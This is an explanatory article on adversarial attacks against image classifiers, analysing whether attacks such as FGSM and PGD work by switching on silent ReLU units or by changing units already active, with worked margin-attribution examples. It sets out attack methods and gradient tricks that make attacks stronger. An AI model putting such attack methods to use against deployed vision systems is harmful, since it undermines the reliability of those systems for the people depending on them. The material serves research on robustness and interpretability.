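# Do adversarial attacks on image classifiers switch on inactive neurons or change neurons that are already active?

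## What is an adversarial attack, and what is an inactive neuron?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small change to an image, chosen to make the classifier give the wrong label. The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, which changed the classifier GoogLeNet's label from "panda" to "gibbon". The two pictures look the same to a person.

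Since the attack changes the label, it must also change something inside the network. The network consists of many small computing units, called neurons, and a large share of them are inactive on any one image, meaning they output zero. The attack might make some of these inactive neurons fire, or it might change how strongly neurons fire that were already active on the original image. If it does both, we still need to know which change produces the wrong label.

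### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional neural network turns a grid of pixels into one score for each possible label. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture, use a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 32×32×3 numbers because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The first layer holds filters. A filter here is a block of 5×5×3 = 75 weights, all learned in training. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and adds one more learned number, the bias $b$:

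$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{75}x_{75} + b$$

The result, $z$, is the pre-activation of one unit. Sliding the same filter to the next position gives the pre-activation of another unit. A 5×5 filter fits into a 32×32 image in 28×28 positions, so one filter yields 784 units, and together these make up a channel. Six filters give six channels and 4,704 units. (Some studies call a whole channel a "unit" or a "neuron". The difference matters, because a channel can be on in one corner of the picture and off everywhere else.)

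Each pre-activation then passes through an activation function, most often the ReLU:

$$a = \max(0, z)$$

A ReLU sets a negative pre-activation to zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. A unit is "off" when its output is zero and "on" when its output is positive.

The next convolutional layer does the same to the first layer's outputs, with filters that span all six channels. First-layer filters often detect edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones tend to detect larger structures such as eyes or letters. Pooling layers between some of the convolutional layers shrink the maps. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each 2×2 block, so a block holding 1, 1, 5 and 6 passes on the 6. A unit can therefore fire and still have no effect on later layers if a neighbour in the same block fires harder.

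At the end come fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer before. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used a fairly typical small network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It has two convolutional layers of 64 filters, a pooling layer, two convolutional layers of 128 filters, another pooling layer, two fully connected layers of 256 ReLU units, and ten outputs. The second of those 256-unit layers is the penultimate layer. The network multiplies its outputs by a set of weights for each class and sums them, which gives ten raw scores, the logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the label is simply the class with the largest logit. An attack succeeds when the logit of some wrong class overtakes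 that of the true class. (Because each logit is a sum, one can also divide its change among the units that feed it.)

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

An adversarial example $x' = x + \delta$ is the original image $x$ plus a small perturbation $\delta$. Attacks usually keep $\delta$ small with an $L_\infty$ limit, which means that no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$. Other attacks limit the Euclidean length of $\delta$ ($L_2$) or the number of pixels changed ($L_0$). An $L_\infty$ attack therefore tends to change nearly every pixel slightly, while an $L_0$ attack changes a few pixels a lot.

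Slight changes to an image can matter because their effects can add up. Goodfellow and colleagues argued this using a single weighted sum with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. If the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon = 0.007$ and $m = 0.1$, it grows by only 0.05 for 75 inputs, but by 2.15 for 3,072 inputs, the number of values in a 32×32 colour image. Whether such a change moves a ReLU unit's input across zero depends on how far from zero it started.

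To find the right direction for a whole network, the attacker uses the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a network with weights $\theta$ gives the true class $y$ a low probability. Its gradient with respect to the image tells the attacker, pixel by pixel, which way to move in order to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of full size along the sign of that gradient:

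$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the one big step with many small ones of size $\alpha$, recomputing the gradient each time. This is the basic iterative method (BIM). The version known as projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, uses the same update and restarts it from many random points near the original image:

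$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y))\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ pulls the image back inside the size limit whenever a step leaves it. For an $L_\infty$ limit, that means clipping each pixel. Kurakin and colleagues ran both methods on 50,000 photographs. For limits up to about 48 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the small steps of the iterative attack produced finer perturbations and fooled the classifier more often. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest $\delta$ that produces the desired class. It minimises the size of $\delta$ plus a penalty that disappears only once that class has the largest logit.

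FGSM and PGD as written above are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. A targeted attack picks one wrong class $t$ in advance and steps so as to lower the loss for that class. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted FGSM as

$$x' = x - \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

On a dataset with a thousand classes, untargeted and targeted attacks can produce very different mistakes. Kurakin and colleagues observed that an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, whereas an attack that targets the class the network considers least likely can make it mistake a dog for an airplane. The second mistake may well require larger changes inside the network, so a finding about one kind of attack may not apply to the other.

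If a neuron's pre-activation is below zero, a tiny change to the image leaves its output at zero, so it contributes nothing to the gradient that all these methods use. FGSM computes its gradient once, at the original image, so neurons that are inactive there don't affect the direction of its step. The step may well switch some of them on, but only as a side effect. PGD and BIM recompute the gradient at each step, so a neuron that comes on early can influence the later steps.

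### Two hypotheses and a missing third

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019) come closest to stating the two hypotheses outright in *NIC*, which presents a detector for adversarial images. They argue that attacks exploit two "channels" (not channels in the convolutional sense). In the "provenance" channel, small changes in one layer lead to a different set of active neurons in the next. In the "activation value" channel, the set of active neurons looks normal but their values do not. They compare the network to an ordinary computer program. A ReLU is in effect an if-statement, and an attack can change either which branch the program takes or the values computed along the same branch.

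Ma and colleagues illustrate adversarial attacks with a toy network that has neurons 1 to 5 in one layer and 6 to 8 in the next. An image of class A activates neurons 1, 2 and 3, which lead to 6 and 7. An image of class B activates 2, 3 and 4, which lead to 7 and 8. When an attacker perturbs an image of class A, neurons 1, 2 and 3 still fire, but a slight change in neuron 1 makes 7 and 8 fire in the next layer, and the label becomes B. In another example, an image of class B activates the expected neurons, but with such unusual strengths that A gets the higher score. Ma and colleagues expect the effect to depend on the attack. $L_\infty$ attacks such as FGSM would mostly shift values in the first few layers, $L_0$ attacks would tend to change the set of active neurons, and $L_2$ attacks could do either. The diagrams are only illustrations and do not measure how often each effect occurs.

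The idea that inactive neurons may hide errors also comes from software testing. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *DeepXplore* that ordinary test images leave most of a network's neurons inactive, much as a poor set of tests leaves parts of a program unrun, and that the unused part may contain errors. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, described attacks as raising some activations and lowering others. This description fits both hypotheses, because an inactive neuron that goes from 0 to 2 and an active one that goes from 3 to 5 have both been "promoted".

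An attack can also switch active neurons off, which the usual wording of the question leaves out. In the toy network, perturbing the image of class A switched on neuron 8 but switched off neuron 6, which normally fires for class A. Switching off should be treated as a separate case because an attack could in principle flip the label purely by switching off units that support the true class, without switching any on. Under attack, a ReLU unit can therefore stay off, stay on (usually at a different strength), switch on, or switch off. Only a unit that stays off is certain to have no part in the changed score.

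### Three meanings of "active"

All of this assumes that one can tell whether a unit is active, and here studies differ.

Under the simplest rule, which Ma and colleagues use, a unit is active if its output is above zero. The rule fits ReLU networks exactly because a unit with an output of zero adds nothing to the next layer.

Other studies count a neuron as active when its output exceeds a threshold. Pei and colleagues let the user choose the threshold, which may be zero or higher. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, rescale each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 and then try thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. In their six-neuron example, four neurons are active at a threshold of 0 and only one at 0.75. *DeepGauge* (2018) criticises using one threshold for all neurons, because a neuron whose outputs are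 always small will hardly ever count as active, however much it varies within its own range.

The strictest rule uses a unit's outputs over a whole dataset. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wanted to match channels to concepts such as "lamp" or "wheel". For each channel, they found the level that its output exceeds only 0.5% of the time, over all positions in all images, and kept only the regions above that level. They chose a tight cutoff because, according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a looser one matches channels to general things like colours and textures and misses their more specific sensitivities. The tight cutoff also excludes moderate activity, however, and *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) argues that neurons recognise different concepts at different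 levels of activation.

A hypothetical example shows how much these rules can differ. Suppose a unit outputs 0.6 on the original image and 1.2 on the adversarial one. The outputs in its layer range from 0 to 4 on both images, so its rescaled values are 0.15 and 0.30. Over a large dataset, the unit's output exceeds 1.0 only 0.5% of the time.

| Rule for "active" | Original image | Adversarial image | Apparent effect of the attack |
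|---|---|---|---|
| Output above zero | active | active | an active unit fires harder |
| Rescaled output above 0.2 | inactive | active | an inactive unit switches on |
| Rescaled output above 0.5 | inactive | inactive | none |
| Output in the unit's top 0.5% | inactive | active | an inactive unit switches on |

The unit behaved the same way in every row. Rescaling can also hide a change. If the attack had also raised the largest output in the layer from 4 to 8, the unit's rescaled value would have stayed at 0.15 even though its output doubled.

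The zero rule can mislead in the opposite direction. A unit whose pre-activation rises from −0.02 to 0.03 has technically switched on, so a study that counts such units may report a lot of recruitment that hardly affects any score. But zero is the only cutoff the network itself applies, so from here on "on" means an activation above zero and "off" means exactly zero, unless a study's own threshold is given.

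### Silent units and dead units

A neuron is often inactive for a particular image. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained variants of two common convolutional designs on CIFAR-10 and measured how often ReLU units were active. In layers without skip connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer), the probability that a unit was active was generally below one half and tended to fall from the input towards the output. An attacker therefore has many inactive units to switch on, particularly in the later layers.

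*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) defines a dead unit as one that, at some point in training, begins to output zero on every training image and never recovers. Recovery is hard because a unit stuck at zero passes no gradient back to its own weights, so training has no signal for correcting them. The same paper calls a unit "inactive" only if it outputs zero on the entire training set, a much stronger condition than being off for one picture. The definition of a dead unit covers only training images, so it does not rule out an adversarial image pushing the unit's pre-activation above zero. A unit that is silent on the panda but not dead fires on many other pictures, and training on those pictures set its outgoing weights.

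## How can a changed class score be divided between switched units and units that stayed on?

In the penultimate layer the division is exact and needs only arithmetic, because the network turns that layer's outputs into logits by multiplying and adding. Let $a_j$ be the output of unit $j$ and $w_{kj}$ the weight that connects it to class $k$. The logit of class $k$ is then

$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,a_j + c_k$$

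where $c_k$ is a fixed bias. If an attack turns the true class $y$ into a wrong class $t$, the number to follow is the margin, $m = s_t - s_y$. It starts out negative and is positive once the label has flipped. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, build their attack on ReLU networks around the same difference. Subtracting one logit from the other gives

$$m = \sum_j d_j\,a_j + (c_t - c_y), \qquad d_j = w_{tj} - w_{yj}$$

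A unit with a positive weight difference $d_j$ favours the wrong class over the true one, and a unit with a negative $d_j$ does the opposite. A unit that feeds both classes equally could double its output without moving the margin at all. The attack changes the image but not the weights or biases, so with $a'_j$ for the output on the adversarial image,

$$\Delta m = \sum_j d_j\,(a'_j - a_j)$$

Each term belongs to one unit, and each unit belongs to one of four groups.

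| Group | Output, original → adversarial | Contribution to the margin change |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on | $a_j \to a'_j$ | $d_j(a'_j - a_j)$ |
| Switched on | $0 \to a'_j$ | $d_j a'_j$ |
| Switched off | $a_j \to 0$ | $-d_j a_j$ |
| Stayed off | $0 \to 0$ | $0$ |

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) and conductance (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018, *How Important Is a Neuron?*) are general methods for crediting hidden units. Both agree with this formula wherever the rest of the network is linear, giving a unit its weight times its change in activation.

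The accounting uses logits because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A single input of 50 raises the output from 0.5 to almost 1 and gets a credit of 0.5. Two inputs of 100 together also raise it to almost 1, so each gets a credit of 0.25, half as much as the input of 50 despite being twice as large.

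### A worked example

Take a penultimate layer of five units, with equal biases for the two classes.

| Unit | Weight difference | Old activation | New activation | Margin change | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | stayed on |
| B | +1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | +0.6 | stayed on |
| C | +1.5 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.6 | switched on |
| D | −1 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | switched off |
| E | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stayed off |

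The margin rises by 2.0, from −2.0 + 1.0 − 0.3 = −1.3 to −1.5 + 1.6 + 0.6 = +0.7. The units that stayed on contribute 1.1 of this rise (55%), the switched-on unit 0.6 (30%) and the switched-off unit 0.3 (15%). E contributes nothing, even though it has the largest weight difference.

The label flips only if the changes add up to more than 1.3, and no group's changes are that large on their own. With only the changes in A and B, the margin would be −0.2; with only C, −0.7; and with only D, −1.0. If we undo the change in C and keep the rest, the margin is +0.1 and the label still flips. If we undo A and B instead, the margin is −0.4 and the label stays correct. So the attack needs A and B plus either C or D, and either is enough even though C moves the margin twice as far as D.

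A and B are only indispensable as a pair, though. Undoing A alone leaves the margin at +0.2, and undoing B alone leaves it at +0.1, so no single unit in the layer is necessary for the wrong label. Three different studies of this one attack could therefore report that half of the units that changed had switched, that most of the margin change came from units that had been on all along, and that the label would have flipped without any silent unit coming on. All three would be right. (Undoing a change on paper is easy, but establishing what a real network would do takes an intervention on its activations.)

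Percentages can also be misleading, because contributions can have opposite signs. Suppose D had a weight difference of +1 instead of −1, so that switching it off hurt the attack. The margin would then go from −0.7 to +0.7, and the shares would be 79% for the units that stayed on, 43% for C and −21% for D. With thousands of units, a group's total may be close to zero because its members barely changed or because large changes cancelled. The total doesn't distinguish these cases, so a study that measures penultimate activations should ideally also report each group's positive and negative sums.

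The division also depends on what counts as a unit. Many convolutional networks average each channel over all its positions just before the final weights. Suppose a channel has 49 positions, of which 10 are on for the original image and 20 for the adversarial one. The channel's average is positive for both images, so the channel counts as having stayed on, even though at least 10 of its positions switched on. Because averaging is linear, one can instead divide the score change by position, giving each position a weight difference of $d_j/49$. The total is the same, but more of it may count as switching.

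### Why earlier layers have no single answer

One layer further back, there is no longer a unique way to divide the change. A ReLU multiplies its input by a gate that is either 0 or 1. In *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025) use this to describe a network's output as a sum over paths, each running from an input value through one unit per layer to the output. A path contributes its input value times all the weights and gates along it, so a single gate of 0 makes its contribution zero. In Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, a unit in the first of the two 256-unit layers reaches each logit by 256 paths, one through each unit of the next layer. That unit's effect on the margin depends on which of those 256 units are on, which the attack may also change.

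A small hypothetical network shows the problem. Two first-layer units, P and Q, feed a later unit V, which adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. V has a weight difference of +1. The attack raises P, which is already on, from 0.5 to 1.0. It also raises Q's pre-activation from −0.4 to 0.8, so Q switches on and its output goes from 0 to 0.8. V's pre-activation rises from −0.5 to 0.8, so V switches on too and the margin grows by 0.8.

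The share of that 0.8 due to P depends on whether we change P or Q first. If we change P first, V's pre-activation only reaches zero, so the margin doesn't change, and changing Q then adds the full 0.8. If we change Q first, V's output becomes 0.3, and changing P adds the other 0.5.

| Method | P (stayed on) | Q (switched on) |
|---|---|---|
| Change P, then Q | 0 | 0.80 |
| Change Q, then P | 0.50 | 0.30 |
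| Average of the two orders | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Conductance, straight line between the images | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| DeepLIFT, basic rule | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Every row adds up to 0.8. The average over all orders is called the Shapley value in game theory. Conductance gradually changes the original image into the adversarial one and adds up each unit's small effects along the path. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that this is the same as multiplying each small change in the unit's output by the gradient at that point and summing the results. In the example, Q stays off for the first third of the path and V for slightly more than half, and P and Q get credit only for their changes after V comes on. DeepLIFT's basic rule does not depend on the path and credits P and Q in proportion to their total changes, 0.5 and 0.8.

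These rows are conventions, and none is the true one, but the choice between them can matter a great deal. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss a small network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, both of which start at zero. Their basic rule, like several gradient methods, gives all the credit to whichever input is smaller. A refined rule, which averages over two orders, gives each input half.

The division depends on the layer as well as the order. At V's layer, the entire 0.8 comes from a unit that switched on, but one layer earlier, up to 0.5 of it comes from a unit that stayed on. If P alone had risen to 1.8, V would still have switched on, with no switching in the layer below. Similarly, in the toy network of Ma and colleagues, a slight change in an active neuron made a silent one fire in the next layer. The same error can therefore be attributed to switched units at one layer and to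 units that stayed on at another.

One might hope to escape by treating the whole network at once. Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, write the network as $\hat f(x, \nu)$, where $x$ is the image and $\nu$ is the on/off pattern, a list of zeros and ones that one can vary separately. If $\hat f$ stands for the margin, its change splits into a part for the values and a part for the pattern:

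$$\Delta m = \big[\hat f(x',\nu) - \hat f(x,\nu)\big] + \big[\hat f(x',\nu') - \hat f(x',\nu)\big]$$

But one can equally well change the pattern first:

$$\Delta m = \big[\hat f(x,\nu') - \hat f(x,\nu)\big] + \big[\hat f(x',\nu') - \hat f(x,\nu')\big]$$

The two versions can give different results even for a single unit. Q has a weight of +1 to the output, and its pre-activation rises from −0.4 to 0.8. If the image changes first, the output stays the same until the gate opens, which adds 0.8. If the gate opens first, the output falls by 0.4, and changing the image then adds 1.2. Opening the gate therefore contributes either +0.8 or −0.4. The second figure relies on an impossible state, because a ReLU's gate is never open when its pre-activation is negative. The penultimate-layer accounting avoids this problem by crediting a unit with its whole change in output and using "on" and "off" only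 as labels.

Max pooling also complicates the division. In *Switched Linear Projections and Inactive State Sensitivity for Deep Neural Network Interpretability*, Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019) count a unit as inactive whenever another unit in its pooling block has a larger output. By that definition, a unit can "switch on" with no change in its own output if the larger outputs in its block fall below its own.

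Some methods divide a class score exactly across the whole network, but they divide it among pixels instead of hidden units. Szymanski and colleagues describe how, for any one image, the units that are on form a single linear map from pixels to logits. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) arranges this map as a matrix with one row per class. Each row contains a contribution from every pixel and one combined contribution from the biases, and these sum to the logit. If an attack altered only one pixel's contributions, the squared change in the logits would equal the squared change in the matrix. For six attacks on ImageNet classifiers, the median ratio of the logit change to the matrix change, both squared, was 0.23 or less, so the altered contributions cancelled one another more than they added up. A large internal change is therefore weak evidence of a large effect on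 the scores, and the same caution applies to counts of switched units.

### What a gradient step can and cannot use

The gradient of the margin with respect to the image, taken through the penultimate layer, is

$$\nabla_x m = \sum_j d_j\, g_j\, \nabla_x z_j$$

where $z_j$ is the unit's pre-activation and $g_j$ is its gate, 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. In the worked example, the gates of C and E are shut on the original image. A first step therefore works by lowering A and D and raising B, and takes no account of the two units with the largest weight differences. C may come on anyway, for instance because its filter resembles B's, so that the same pixel changes raise both. Once C is on, it enters the gradient with a weight difference of 1.5, more than any other active unit, and later steps push it up directly. D drops out of the gradient when it reaches zero. E never enters.

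Jin and colleagues' attack explicitly sets the outgoing weights of inactive ReLUs to zero each time it computes a direction. With PGD's random start, however, units close to zero may already have switched when the attack computes its first gradient.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, describe two resulting errors. "Wrong blocking" concerns a unit just below zero that the attacker would gain from raising. The gradient through it is zero, although a small push would switch it on. "Over transmission" concerns a unit just above zero, such as D, that the attacker would gain from lowering. According to the gradient, lowering D's pre-activation by 1.0 should add 1.0 to the margin, but D reaches zero after 0.3, and lowering it further adds nothing.

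Errors like these can be common. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) ran FGSM with a limit of 8/255 on a small CIFAR-10 network and found that 7.73% of the ReLU units switched on or off. In 20.60% of cases, a different input became the largest in a max-pooling block.

If blocked gradients hold back the first step more than the later ones, repairing them should help one-step attacks most. Lee and Chandrakasan tested this by leaving the network unchanged but computing the attacker's gradient as if each ReLU were a softplus, a smooth curve that also passes some gradient below zero. They smoothed max pooling in the same way. The effect was largest for a 28-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers, whose accuracy fell from 49.74% to 39.69% under FGSM but only from 4.06% to 3.79% under PGD. For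 their small CIFAR-10 network, the difference was about one point for FGSM and almost nothing for PGD. The FGSM figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because the repaired gradient was used for a second attempt on the images where plain FGSM had failed.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, found something similar with ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier. A smoothed gradient cut its accuracy under a one-step attack from 16.9% to 12.9%. They used a steep softplus whose slope is

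$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-10z}}$$

Under this rule, a unit at −0.01 passes 48% of the gradient and a unit at −1 passes almost none, so the change mainly lets through gradient from inactive units that are close to switching on. The rule also weakens the gradient of units just above zero, which corrects over-transmission, so the four-point drop can't be attributed to inactive units alone.

Studies differ on what the blocked gradient means for robustness. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of networks that detect intrusions into computer systems, attributes the robustness of its ReLU models to this blocking. Lee and Chandrakasan consider it a superficial reason for an attack to fail, because adversarial images may still exist where the gradient doesn't lead. Their view looks better supported for image classifiers, since little accuracy survived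 PGD in their tests.

The gradient argument gives good reason to expect that an attack's first step acts through units that are already on, but it doesn't limit how much switched units contribute by the end. After forty steps, C might contribute more to the margin than A and B together.

### Units near zero, and units that are never off

The output of a ReLU is continuous, so a unit that barely switches on adds little to the margin. Suppose a unit with C's weight difference of 1.5 switches on by going from a pre-activation of −0.01 to +0.01. It adds 0.015 to the margin. If it had already been on, the same shift of 0.02 would have added 0.03. The gradient, however, jumps from zero to its full value when the unit switches on, so a tiny switch may matter mostly because later attack steps can then use that gradient.

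Whether an attack can switch on an inactive unit also depends on how far below zero the unit's pre-activation starts. In the earlier calculation, the attack changed a sum of 75 inputs by only about 0.05, so it could switch on such a unit only if the pre-activation was already above roughly −0.05. This limit doesn't apply to deeper units, because the changes they receive have built up over several layers.

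The four groups also depend on the ReLU itself. Some convolutional networks use smooth activation functions instead, among them the GELU of Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*:

$$\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is at most $z$. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) interprets the formula as the average output of a gate that opens whenever the input exceeds a random threshold. If the threshold is fixed at zero, the function is a ReLU. If the threshold follows a standard normal distribution, the gate is open 49.6% of the time at $z = -0.01$ and 50.4% at $z = +0.01$, so there is no abrupt switch at zero.

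A GELU unit with a negative pre-activation outputs a small negative number. The output is about −0.05 at −2 and about −0.16 at −1, so raising the pre-activation from −2 to −1 lowers the output. Such a unit also passes some gradient, so the first step of an attack can act through it. The formula for $\Delta m$ remains exact because it doesn't depend on the activation being a ReLU, but the groups are no longer sharply separated. If we call a GELU unit "off" whenever its pre-activation is negative, a unit like E, with a weight difference of +2, stays off as it moves from −2 to −1 but still changes the margin by −0.23.

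A smooth activation function can still have a true off state. Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is exactly zero for all negative inputs and curves upwards gradually for positive ones, so the four groups apply to it unchanged. But *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey of methods that train networks on adversarial images, lists GELU and the similar SiLU among the usual replacements for ReLU in such training, so some networks built to resist attacks have no sharp off state. A study of these networks has to choose a cutoff for "off" and report what the units below it contribute.

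## Does a small perturbation change which units are on?

A ReLU network is a single linear map as long as its on/off pattern stays fixed, so each pixel has a fixed weight for each class score. The images that share a pattern form a linear region. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares two patterns by their Hamming distance, the number of units that are on in one and off in the other.

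Inside one region, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by exactly

$$\Delta m = \nabla_x m \cdot \delta$$

If an attack never left the region of the original image, every silent unit would stay silent, and the attack would work entirely through units that were already on. To leave the region, it has to push at least one unit's pre-activation across zero. (In a network with max pooling, a change in which unit wins a pooling block also ends the region.)

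### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are easy to attack because they behave too much like one big weighted sum. Their arithmetic for a single sum carries over to a whole network. An ImageNet classifier that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose each of them affects the margin with a weight of 0.001, positive or negative, and the attacker shifts each by 0.007 in the helpful direction. The margin then rises by

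$$0.007 \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 1.05$$

If the attacker chose the directions at random instead, most of the shifts would cancel and the margin would typically move by about $0.007 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.003$. The attack moves the margin further because its changes, though no larger than the random ones, all shift it in the same direction. This calculation does not depend on any inactive unit switching on.

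Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, point out that FGSM works even though it relies on a linear approximation, which supports the explanation. For a network with one hidden layer, they also divide the change in the output into a term that looks like the response of a linear classifier and a second term that is zero unless some ReLU flips. This is the split described earlier, in which the on/off pattern changes before the image does, so the first term includes the contribution of units that have just come on as well as those that stayed on.

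### How linear are real classifiers?

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) tested the linear explanation on the ImageNet classifiers AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. Using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that pushed the true class out of the network's top five predictions. They used two attacks, one based on the L-BFGS optimisation method and one based on the sign of the gradient.

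If a network were linear everywhere, a perturbation would change the score by the same amount whatever image it was added to. Feeding the network the perturbation alone would then give the same number, apart from a constant due to biases. Luo and colleagues compared the two numbers for the raw score of the true class and found them completely unrelated. This is probably because a faint noise pattern on its own switches on a very different set of units from a photograph of a dog.

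The network was much closer to linear near the original image. Luo and colleagues drew a straight line between the score at the original image and the score at twice the minimal perturbation, then checked how far the real score at the halfway point was from that line. The error was orders of magnitude smaller than under the assumption of linearity everywhere. This is a lenient test, because that assumption had failed completely and the test checks only one point on the line. Still, it suggests that the score of the true class changes roughly in proportion to the size of the perturbation, up to about the size an attacker needs.

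Luo and colleagues also found that the perturbation's position in the image mattered. Keeping only the part on the object lowered accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation did, while keeping only the part on the background left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher. They suggest that units responding to the object are already on and pass changes along linearly, while silent units elsewhere pass on nothing. That would fit an attack that works through active units. But both attacks follow the gradient, which silent units block, so the experiment doesn't show what a perturbation designed to switch on background units would have done.

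As the perturbation grew, each further increase changed the score less. Luo and colleagues attribute this to more units switching off, with their ReLUs returning zero, although they give no count. Once a unit reaches zero, like unit D in the earlier example, the attacker gains nothing more from it. If they are right, larger perturbations lose effect partly because active units have already switched off, and any silent units that come on don't make up the difference.

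The perturbations were also closely fitted to the pixel weights of one particular image. Cropping the attacked picture to the object and resizing it raised AlexNet's top-five accuracy from 0.5% to 78.0%, almost the 78.4% it had without any attack. The crop moves each pixel change to a place where different weights apply, so the changes no longer add up. (An attacker who knows about the crop can simply attack the cropped picture.)

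### Why a straight line can hide switching

Many units can switch even when the score curve is almost straight. Suppose an attack turns on 1,000 units in the penultimate layer, each with an output of 0.02 and a weight difference of +1 or −1 at random. Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of around $0.02 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.6$. If the units that stayed on move the margin by 10, the curve will still look nearly straight.

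An attacker has no reason to leave the signs to chance. If all 1,000 units had a weight difference of +1, they would add 20 and the curve would bend sharply upwards. Approximate linearity therefore limits the net effect that switching units has on the score, but not the number of units that switch.

### How close is the nearest boundary?

That number could be large simply because networks have so many units. Jamil, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, recorded 17 ReLU layers of ResNet-50, with between 100,352 and 802,816 units each and about 6.3 million in total. An attack stays in the original region only if none of these units crosses zero. If one unit in 100,000 lay close enough to zero to flip, the attack would switch 63 units.

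Yu and Gao argue that the regions of deep networks are typically small, so even a very short gradient step can land in another one, where the gradient may be quite different. They support this with the geometry of ReLU networks and a drawing of a three-unit network whose input space has five regions. They do not measure how many region boundaries an attack on a real classifier crosses.

Some theoretical results suggest that small perturbations flip few units. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, a 2021 paper, proves that few neurons in networks with random weights have inputs close to zero. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that, in a wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, a small attack step flips only a vanishing share of the units. But they assume that every unit's bias is larger than anything the step can add to its weighted sum. For images with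 many pixels, the proof requires a bias so large that it also outweighs the image's contribution, so nearly every unit would be permanently on or off. Trained networks are unlikely to meet that condition. Both results also concern shares of units, so they still allow thousands of flips in a network the size of ResNet-50.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues expect the choice of attack to matter. An iterative attack takes many small steps, each of which is nearly linear. They say that, depending on the dataset and the size limit, an attacker may sometimes do better by applying the full perturbation in one step to flip more units.

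In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) designed an attack that deliberately crosses regions. They draw a straight line from the original image to an image of the target class and track the network's scores along it. The scores follow a path made of straight pieces, and each bend occurs where one ReLU switches on or off. The attack then reproduces this path while changing only a few pixels. In each region, it computes the local linear map, moves in the direction that follows the path until it reaches a boundary, and recomputes the map on the other side. Sometimes the direction computed from the new map leads straight back across the boundary, so the attack can't progress. Allowing one more pixel to change lets the attack continue.

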